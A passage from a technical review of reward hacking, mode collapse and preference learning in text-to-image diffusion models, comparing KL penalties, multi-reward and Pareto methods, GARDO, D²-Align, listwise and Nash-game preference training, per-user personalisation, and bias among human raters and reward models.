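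Researchers disagree about whether the penalty prevents hacking or only postpones it. If it only slows training, stopping an unpenalised run early would work just as well. Liu and colleagues reject this explanation because their penalised generators eventually reached nearly the same reward as unpenalised ones and still made good images. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, using PPO with a second network that predicts the final reward from a half-denoised latent. Once their runs with and without a penalty had reached similar rewards, the images showed similar signs of hacking.

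Liu and colleagues have the stronger evidence, since they give figures while the other paper describes how the images looked. The DiffusionNFT results lie somewhere between those of the two papers. As the penalised generator's GenEval score rose from 0.72 to 0.90, its PickScore and HPSv3 scores fell, so the penalty didn't stop the decline. But at 0.90 its HPSv3 score was 10.04, compared with 5.66 for the unpenalised generator at 0.94.

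The disagreement may depend partly on the reward. Among all generators with the same average reward, the ideal solution is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. If the reward is for drawing four cups, many attractive pictures qualify, and staying close to the reference model favours them. But if glossy skin raises the score, even the closest generator with a very high score may have to make skin glossy. A KL penalty should therefore be better at protecting qualities that don't affect the reward than at preventing faults that increase it.

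Early stopping avoids the extra computation, but someone has to notice the problem in time. The training score keeps rising, so it won't reveal the problem. Another scorer may not reveal it either, as Wang and colleagues' results with HPSv2 show, and a scorer that rates single images won't detect a loss of variety. Someone has to look at samples from several prompts, and from several starting points for each prompt.

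### Several rewards at once

A second reward can preserve qualities that the first does not measure. When Liang and colleagues trained on GenEval alone, the images contained the right objects, but the backgrounds were simplified or missing. Adding HPSv2.1 restored richer scenes. They found that this delayed reward hacking and made it milder, but shortcuts could still dominate with enough training, so they also recommend early stopping.

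Training on several rewards at once usually improves each one less than training on it alone. Liang and colleagues' method raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score to 0.98 when GenEval was the only reward, and to 0.92 when CLIP and HPSv2.1 were added with equal weight. The HPSv2.1 score reached 0.364 alone and 0.313 in the mixture. In experiments by He and colleagues, text accuracy improved much more slowly when it had 80% of the weight and ImageReward and an aesthetic scorer split the rest.

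In a weighted sum, a gain on one reward can also offset a loss on another. To see which rewards conflict, Ba, Zhang and colleagues trained a generator on CLIP alone in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026). After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen 7.3%, while two scores fitted to human preferences had fallen 2.8% and 4.4%. If training had also included those two scores with small weights, the total could still have risen while both fell.

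Ba and colleagues think the deeper problem is that all prompts share one target. The best possible score for a plain white wall may be lower than for a mountain sunset, and training that keeps pushing the wall's score up can succeed only by exploiting the scorer. They write the usual loss as a constant target minus the weighted rewards. The constant has no effect on the gradient, so the target can't cause hacking by itself, but the lack of any point at which an image counts as good enough can.

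Their method sets such a point for each prompt. It generates a set of candidate images and keeps the Pareto frontier. An image is on the frontier if no other candidate scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. Suppose three images have CLIP and HPSv2 scores of (0.30, 0.26), (0.28, 0.28) and (0.27, 0.25). The third drops out because it scores lower than the first on both rewards. The other two stay because each beats the other on one reward. Training then matches new images that fall short of the frontier to points on it and backpropagates the remaining distance through the reward models. A vision-language model checks for early signs of collapse. If it finds any, it removes the reward model responsible, and training resumes from an earlier checkpoint.

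An average can hide how few images improve on every reward. Ba and colleagues report a win rate of nearly 80% with human raters. By their stricter automatic measure, 48.0% of images beat the baseline on two rewards at once, and only 17.1% did so on all four.

### GARDO's selective penalty

He and colleagues argue that a KL penalty is needed only where the reward is wrong. GARDO looks for images whose reward is suspiciously high compared with the opinions of two other scorers. Let $w(\cdot)$ be the share of the batch that an image beats under a given scorer. Its uncertainty is

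$$U(x) = w_{\text{reward}}(x) - \tfrac12\big[w_{\text{aesthetic}}(x) + w_{\text{ImageReward}}(x)\big]$$

GARDO penalises only the images with the highest uncertainty, starting with the top 10% and adjusting this share during training. Suppose an image beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy but only 20% on the aesthetic score and 30% on ImageReward. Its uncertainty is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, where 0.25 is the mean of 0.20 and 0.30, so it would probably be penalised.

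It also replaces the reference model with the current generator after at most 100 steps, or sooner if the two diverge. The penalty then limits how fast the generator changes, but no longer limits how far it can move from the original model.

GARDO's third component protects variety directly. It measures how far each image is from its nearest neighbour in the group, using features from an image-recognition network, and multiplies positive advantages by this distance. An unusual image with an above-average reward therefore affects training more than one that resembles the others. GARDO leaves negative advantages unchanged, so the generator isn't rewarded for images that are unusual but bad.

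With Flow-GRPO, this combination reached the same GenEval score as training without a penalty, and variety was higher than at the start. Without the third component, variety was 19.98 instead of 24.95. HPSv3 recovered most of its loss but stayed slightly below the original generator's level. With DiffusionNFT, GARDO raised HPSv3 to 12.17, but variety was only 14.57, about a third lower than the original generator's. The method also depends on the two extra scorers. If they give high scores to the same flaw as the training reward does, the uncertainty will be low and the image will not be penalized. He and colleagues did not test the results with human raters.

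### Correcting the direction of the reward

A KL penalty limits how far the generator moves. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to change the direction in which the reward moves it. They say preference mode collapse occurs when aligned generators converge on a few high-scoring faces, styles and lighting effects. They noticed that HPSv2.1 gives glossy pictures inflated scores, and that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowers the score of such a picture. Their method, D²-Align, learns a correction of this kind instead of relying on hand-picked words.

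HPSv2.1 compares an image embedding with a prompt embedding $e$. D²-Align adds a learned vector $b$ to the prompt embedding and subtracts it, rescales both results to length one, and extrapolates from one to the other:

$$e_{\pm} = \frac{e \pm b}{\|e \pm b\|}, \qquad \tilde e = e_- + 1.5\,(e_+ - e_-)$$

The corrected reward compares the image with $\tilde e$ instead of $e$. The first stage freezes the generator and trains $b$ for 3,000 steps to raise the corrected reward of the generator's images. The second stage fixes $b$ and trains the generator on the corrected reward for 20 steps by backpropagation.

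Chen and colleagues believe that $b$ counteracts the scorer's bias. Part of the benefit may also come from a pull towards the original generator, as with a KL penalty. For a small $b$ at right angles to $e$, the corrected embedding is approximately $e + 2b$, so the reward gains a term that depends on how well the image matches $b$. Since $b$ was chosen in the first stage to suit the original generator's images, this term is larger for images that resemble them.

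The 3,200 prompts written to measure the collapse ask for particular faces, art styles, numbers of objects and kinds of lighting. The table shows results for FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward. Face similarity is the average similarity between generated faces, so lower is better. For the other three variety measures, higher is better.

| Generator | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
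|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.623 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO with the corrected reward | 0.319 | 0.641 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

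Flow-GRPO has the highest HPSv2.1 score and the least variety. Its style coverage is a quarter of the original generator's, which means it often fails to produce the style a prompt asks for. Adding CLIP to the reward improved Flow-GRPO on all four measures of variety, but it lowered DanceGRPO's style coverage from 0.130 to 0.108.

Human raters saw the same pattern. Twenty people chose which set of images, from the first five generators in the table, best delivered the requested variety. For lighting and colour, they chose Flow-GRPO 7.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3%, the original generator 26.7% and D²-Align 33.7%. Random choices would give each generator 20%. In a separate study of 100 ordinary prompts, D²-Align was the overall favourite in 48.2% of choices. Together, these results are the best evidence that a generator can become more popular without becoming more uniform, though all the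 prompts in the variety study came from Chen and colleagues' own benchmark.

### Whether avoiding the gradient helps

Chen and colleagues' table is weak evidence that black-box methods are riskier, because the methods it compares were trained for different numbers of steps. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, which don't use the reward gradient, lost much of their variety over 300 steps. SRPO and D²-Align, which do use it, lost little or gained some, but they trained for only 20 steps. SRPO's HPSv2.1 score also ended below the original generator's, so it can hardly have over-optimised that reward.

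The last row of the table is more informative because it changes the reward but keeps DanceGRPO's algorithm. All four measures of variety improved, and the GenEval score recovered most of its loss. The gain in HPSv2.1 also shrank, from 0.051 to 0.009, so the generator may have stayed varied partly because it moved less towards images that HPSv2.1 scores highly. Either way, the collapse depended on the reward and on how far training optimized it, in a method that never used the reward's gradient.

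Black-box methods also differ from one another. In He and colleagues' experiments without a penalty, Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT reached almost the same GenEval score, but DiffusionNFT's images were less varied and had lower HPSv3 scores. In the SQDF experiments described earlier, variety fell both with backpropagation (ReFL and DRaFT) and without it (DDPO).

How the gradient is computed may still affect which flaws a generator develops. A policy gradient can reinforce only what the generator samples, such as a slightly darker or more colourful picture. Backpropagation can also push towards fine patterns that sampling would almost never produce, perhaps including the cat-like fur that DRaFT gave to dogs and mice. This is a reason to expect different kinds of reward hacking, but none of these experiments used human judges to compare the two methods at equal reward and with the same penalty.

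There is even less evidence for DPO. Its best-documented failure is that prediction errors rise even on the preferred images. This can happen without a reward model, so it isn't reward hacking in the usual sense. But versions of DPO that train on new images can exploit a score. Liu and colleagues' online DPO collapsed when β was too small, and SAIL's images began to look alike when the generator trained only on its own labels. Standard DPO generates no new images during training with which to exploit a scorer, but it also barely raised HPSv2.1 in the DanceGRPO comparison, so it had little opportunity to exploit that reward.

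## What pairwise labels leave out

A generator can avoid reward hacking and still learn the wrong thing, because a preference pair records only which image one person chose, not how much better that image seemed or whether either image was good. Some researchers try to recover the missing information from existing choices, while others collect a different kind of data.

### Strength of preference

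Suppose 95% of people prefer a portrait with slightly warmer light to an otherwise identical one, and 95% also prefer a hand with five fingers to a hand with six. The Bradley–Terry model gives both pairs the same score gap, $\log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$. Most people would mind the sixth finger far more than the cooler light, but the gap doesn't reflect this because it measures only how consistently people choose.

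Splitting a larger set of images into pairs loses more information. Pick-a-Pic has several images for many of its prompts, and Diffusion-DPO treats an image that narrowly lost to an excellent one just like an image that lost to a mediocre one. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, train on all the images for a prompt at once. In their listwise method, Diffusion LAIR, PickScore gives each of the $N$ images a score $r_i$, which becomes a weight:

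$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{r_j/\tau}} - \frac{1}{N}$$

The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest-scoring image. At τ = 1, scores of 21.2, 21.1 and 19.4 give weights of +0.15, +0.10 and −0.25. Pairwise training could use the second image as a loser against the first, but LAIR gives both positive weights.

Let $u_i$ be the implicit reward, meaning how far the generator's denoising error on image $i$ falls below the reference model's. The loss and its minimum are

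$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} w_i u_i + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i} u_i^2, \qquad u_i^* = \frac{N w_i}{2\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, the three images have targets of +0.22, +0.16 and −0.38. LAIR therefore has a definite stopping point, unlike Diffusion-DPO.

To test how much the score gaps matter, Wang and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with versions of LAIR that kept only the ranking of the images or only the identity of the best one. The table shows average scores on PartiPrompts.

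| Training | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.24 | 0.274 | 0.165 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.50 | 0.277 | 0.354 |
| LAIR, order only | 21.73 | 0.282 | 0.579 |
| LAIR, best image only | 21.94 | 0.285 | 0.780 |
| LAIR, full scores | 21.99 | 0.286 | 0.811 |

Training with only the best image identified gave 95% of the ImageReward gain that the full scores gave, so the gaps between scores helped only a little. LAIR's large lead over Diffusion-DPO may also be due to less noisy labels, since LAIR learned from PickScore's ratings and Diffusion-DPO learned from people's clicks.

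LAIR also raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 42.4% to 51.4%, compared with 43.3% for Diffusion-DPO. On SDXL it raised the overall score from 55.1% to 59.2%, but counting accuracy fell from 42.8% to 39.7%. No human raters compared the images.

LAIR can't recover how strongly people prefer one image to another, because PickScore learned the differences between its scores from clicks, which only record the image people chose. To capture the strength of a preference, researchers would have to train on direct ratings, which Xu and colleagues collected but didn't use to train ImageReward.

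### When people disagree

Suppose 60% of people prefer style A for some prompt and 40% prefer style B. An accurate Bradley–Terry model gives A a reward $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$ higher than B's. If the reference model makes both styles equally often and β = 0.1, the ideal generator's odds of making A are $e^{0.405/0.1}$, or about 58 to 1, so it makes A about 98% of the time. Even with an accurate reward model and perfect training, the objective turns a modest majority preference into output almost entirely in one style.

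Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general rule for two options. If a share $P_A$ of people prefer A, the ideal model makes it with probability

$$p^*(A) \propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)\,P_A^{1/\beta}$$

At β = 0.1, the objective raises each group's share to the tenth power, so an 80/20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. Their paper is about language models, for which they say β usually ranges from 0.01 to 0.1, but the same rule follows from the objective for images.

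Whether this is a fault depends on how people use the generator. If each person sees one image, the ideal generator, which makes A 98% of the time, gives about 60% of people the style they prefer, while a 60/40 mixture does so for 52%. But many services show four images at once. Someone who prefers B would then find at least one B among the four 87% of the time with the mixture and 7% with the ideal generator.

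Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the KL penalty in two. It rewards varied output, and it also discourages output that the reference model would rarely produce. Giving each part its own weight changes the objective to

$$\max_p\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(c,x)] + \alpha H(p) - \beta H(p,p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where the entropy $H(p)$ measures variety and the cross-entropy $H(p,p_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the average of $-\log p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the model's own output. Setting α = β gives back the usual objective. The ideal solution is now proportional to $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)^{\beta/\alpha}P_A^{1/\alpha}$, so at α = 1 the example returns to 60/40.

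Raising β to 1 in the usual objective would do the same here, but only because the reference model makes both styles equally often. If it made A 1% of the time, the usual objective at β = 1 would raise that to only 1.5%, although most people prefer A. Setting α = 1 and β = 0.1 would raise it to 49%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the trained model never produces an option because the reference model never does, however many people want it. Replacing the KL with another f-divergence (a broad family of such distances) doesn't solve this.

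Slocum and colleagues found that their method made a language model's answers more varied, but quality fell when the entropy weight was too high. They suspect that noisy labels are partly responsible. If everyone prefers A and the 40% who chose B clicked carelessly, producing A 98% of the time is correct. With only one click from each person, we can't distinguish careless answers from a real difference in taste. Asking the same people again could help, because someone who likes B will usually choose it again.

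### Majorities that go in circles

With three options, the majority's choices may not fit any ranking at all. Suppose three equally large groups rank a photograph (A), an oil painting (B) and a cartoon (C) of the same scene:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three equal-sized groups of raters compare images A, B and C. Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so each preference has a two-thirds majority. No single score can match all three majorities, because it would have to place A above B, B above C and C above A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three images the same score and predicts a 50% split for every pair.

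Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, avoid the score by treating alignment as a game between two generators. Each tries to make images that people prefer to the other's, and each pays a penalty for leaving the reference model. The first generator maximises the following quantity and the second minimises it:

$$J(p_1,p_2) = P(x_1 \succ x_2) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1\|p_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_2\|p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

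Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are images from the two generators. At a Nash equilibrium, neither generator can do better by changing on its own. Without the penalty, people would prefer the equilibrium generator's images at least half the time against any rival. In the example, the equilibrium generator makes each style a third of the time. A generator that always made photographs would lose two-thirds of its comparisons with one that always made cartoons. With the penalty, a rival can win more than half the time only if it is further from the reference model than the equilibrium generator is, and its margin above 50% is at most β times the extra KL.

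This guarantee doesn't protect people in the minority. When 60% of people prefer A to B and there is no penalty, the generator makes A every time at equilibrium.

In the practical method, Diff.-NPO, the generator makes eight images for a prompt and learns from the best and the worst. Let $e$ be a model's denoising error on the winner minus its error on the loser. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(-s\,[\,e_\theta - \gamma e_{\mathrm{ref}} - (1-\gamma)\,e_{\mathrm{prev}}\,]\big)$$

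where "prev" is the generator from the previous round and $s$ is the same kind of scale as in Diffusion-DPO. At γ = 1 this is online DPO. At γ = 0 the generator only has to improve on its previous version, and nothing ties it to the original. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, γ = ½ worked best, with an ImageReward score of 0.89, compared with 0.69 at γ = 1.

Averaged over five automatic scorers, Diff.-NPO's images beat the original SDXL's on 77.7% of Pick-a-Pic prompts, compared with 74.2% for online DPO. However, the same scorers had chosen the training pairs. Hu and colleagues ranked the images in each set of eight by their average position under the five scorers, and a ranking can't contain a cycle. The experiment therefore shows that a partly moving reference model helps, much as Kang and colleagues found for Diffusion-DPO, but it doesn't test the method on cyclic preferences, the problem that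 motivated it.

The guarantee also holds only for the ideal solution of the game. The exact update needs each image's win rate against the generator's whole output, which is impractical to estimate, so Diff.-NPO uses the simpler loss without a proof that it reaches the equilibrium. Hu and colleagues do not measure how often people's preferences between images form cycles, but they cite older studies of human decision-making that found intransitive choices.

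### A separate score for each person

Everyone in the three-group example has a consistent ranking. The cycle appears only when researchers pool the groups' answers, and a separate score for each person would remove it. Separate scores would also resolve the 60/40 case, since people who prefer B could get B.

The obstacle is that one person provides few choices. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, reduce what a system has to learn about each user to 50 numbers. They had a vision-language model label 50,000 images for 512 visual attributes, such as art style and colour palette, and trained an autoencoder (a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it) to summarise the attributes in 50 dimensions. A shared network scores any image on these dimensions, and user $k$'s reward is a weighted sum of the scores $s(c,x)$:

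$$r_k(c,x) = (G + b_k)\cdot s(c,x)$$

$G$ contains the weights shared by all users, and $b_k$ is the user's departure from them. Training fits both with the Bradley–Terry model and penalises large departures, so the weights for a user with little history stay close to the average.

Suppose there are only two dimensions, vividness and realism, and one image scores 1.0 higher than another on vividness but 0.5 lower on realism. For a user who gives vividness a weight of 1 and realism a weight of 0.2, the first image's reward is 0.9 higher, and the user would choose it 71% of the time. For a user who reverses those weights, its reward is 0.3 lower and the probability is 43%.

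Bai and colleagues tested their method, PAT, on 631 Pick-a-Pic users, holding out 50 choices from each. It predicted about 77% of these choices correctly, compared with about 69.5% when it used the same weights for every user. Much of the disagreement in the dataset therefore reflects stable differences in taste rather than careless clicking. But all 631 users had made more than 60 choices, so the result is little evidence of how well PAT works for newcomers.

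To make an image for a user, PAT adjusts the generator's starting noise and leaves the generator itself unchanged. It generates an image, backpropagates the user's reward to the noise, updates the noise to raise the reward, and repeats this 30 times. This requires a differentiable reward and makes each image much slower to produce.

GPT-5.5 judged which of two images better suited each user, based on ten of that user's past choices. It chose PAT's image over the one from unmodified Stable Diffusion 3.5 in 63.0% of comparisons, compared with 58.5% for an earlier method that fine-tunes the generator on user profiles and 55.7% for adding a written profile to the prompt. Under PickScore, PAT won only 47.6% of comparisons with the unmodified generator, so a test that used one reward model for all users would have missed the improvement. But the users never saw the new images, and GPT-5.5's judgments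 may not match their taste.

Bai and colleagues warn that preference histories and the weights learned from them may reveal sensitive information. A personalised generator can also reinforce a user's biased preferences, which a shared generator might dilute.

### When both images are poor

A pairwise label records which of two images a person preferred, but not whether either image was good. In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) show winning images from Pick-a-Pic that have obvious artefacts and unnatural colours. They argue that a generator can learn from such pairs which mistake is worse, but not what a good picture looks like.

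Their alternative uses professional photographs as winners. For each photograph, a program finds the most eye-catching region and has an old Stable Diffusion 1.5 model repaint it, usually badly. The original and the damaged copy form a pair that differs mainly in that region. Training first moves the generator towards the photographs by contrasting them with its own images, then applies Diffusion-DPO to the pairs. The first stage matters because real photographs are unlike the generator's initial output. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the pairs alone raised the HPSv3 score only from 5.98 to 6.11, while both stages raised it to 7.33.

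The table compares 512 of these pairs with the 851,000 human-labelled pairs in Pick-a-Pic, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and DrawBench prompts. A higher DeQA score means fewer visible faults.

| Training | ImageReward | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 10.03 | 4.09 |
| Diffusion-DPO, 851,000 human-labelled pairs | 0.97 | 10.79 | 3.96 |
| Two stages, 512 photograph pairs | 1.08 | 12.77 | 4.26 |

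Eighteen people also compared images for 60 prompts and preferred the photograph-trained generator to both others. The improvement extended to anime prompts, where most raters favoured the photograph-trained generator over the original on 11 of 15 prompts and over Diffusion-DPO on 9 of 15. These are small numbers, and the second result is close to an even split.

The method needs no new labels, but it still depends on existing ones through PickScore, which Chen and colleagues used to discard pairs with too little damage and to choose the 512 best photographs. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, training without filtering raised ImageReward from 0.16 to 0.22, and the full procedure raised it to 0.38.

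Real photographs may not be essential either. When Chen and colleagues used popular AI-generated images from the sharing site Civitai as winners, the ImageReward score rose to 0.74, and every other automatic score was also higher than with photographs. The quality of the examples seems to matter more than whether they are real photographs, though scoring models trained mostly on generated images may be biased towards the Civitai style. Choosing popular images also reintroduces human preferences, as votes for single images instead of choices between two.

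### Harm, bias and who the raters are

A rater may find both images offensive and still click on the sharper one. If raters record only which image is better, the label doesn't show that they found both offensive. Xu and colleagues did ask annotators to rate harmlessness, but the final ranking combined it with image quality and prompt alignment.

Judgments of harm may depend on who is asked. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity. Together they judged 1,000 images with their prompts, and 20 to 30 of the groups rated each image. On a five-point scale, raters scored how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought others would find it. Agreement was only 0.24, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers had favoured images on which earlier raters disagreed,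 so agreement on ordinary images would probably be higher.

Differences between groups were modest on average. A woman's harm rating was higher than a man's with probability 0.55, and a Black rater's was higher than a White rater's with probability 0.57. Both differences shrank when raters judged how others would feel.

Such differences can still change a small panel's verdict. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters, drawn either from one ethnic group or from everybody else. Of the 450 images chosen for possible bias, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters would typically flag 24 to 28 that the other panel would pass. Expert raters trained in safety policy and two automatic classifiers all passed 307 of the 450, and each missed many that the larger group considered harmful. The experts' backgrounds are unknown, so the difference may be due to their training, their demographics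 or both. The raters were judging harm, so the study doesn't show that these groups disagree about which picture looks better.

Less is known about the people who labeled the standard preference datasets, though Xu and colleagues report that most of their annotators had at least a college-level education.

Biases in annotators' choices can pass into the reward models and then into the generators. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) traces gender and ethnicity biases from preference datasets into image reward models. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) finds that each of five widely used reward models consistently scores certain demographics higher when images differ mainly in race or gender. Optimising images for these scores made the people in them more sexualised and more alike demographically.

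Mannering and colleagues found that optimizing a reward can override the prompt. They asked the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 reward. After 20 steps, the average attractiveness of the faces, as predicted by a separate network on a scale from 0 to 1, had risen from 0.15 to 0.87. HPSv2.1 rose from 0.284 to 0.348, even though the images no longer matched the prompt. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same reward also made its faces more attractive, as well as noticeably younger and more female.

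Developers can correct a bias without collecting new labels, but only if someone has already noticed it and can measure it. Mannering and colleagues adjust each score by a multiple of the face's predicted attractiveness. They choose the multiple to leave as little information about attractiveness in the score as possible while changing the score as little as possible. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3 from 0.33 to 0.09. They did not train a generator on the corrected score.
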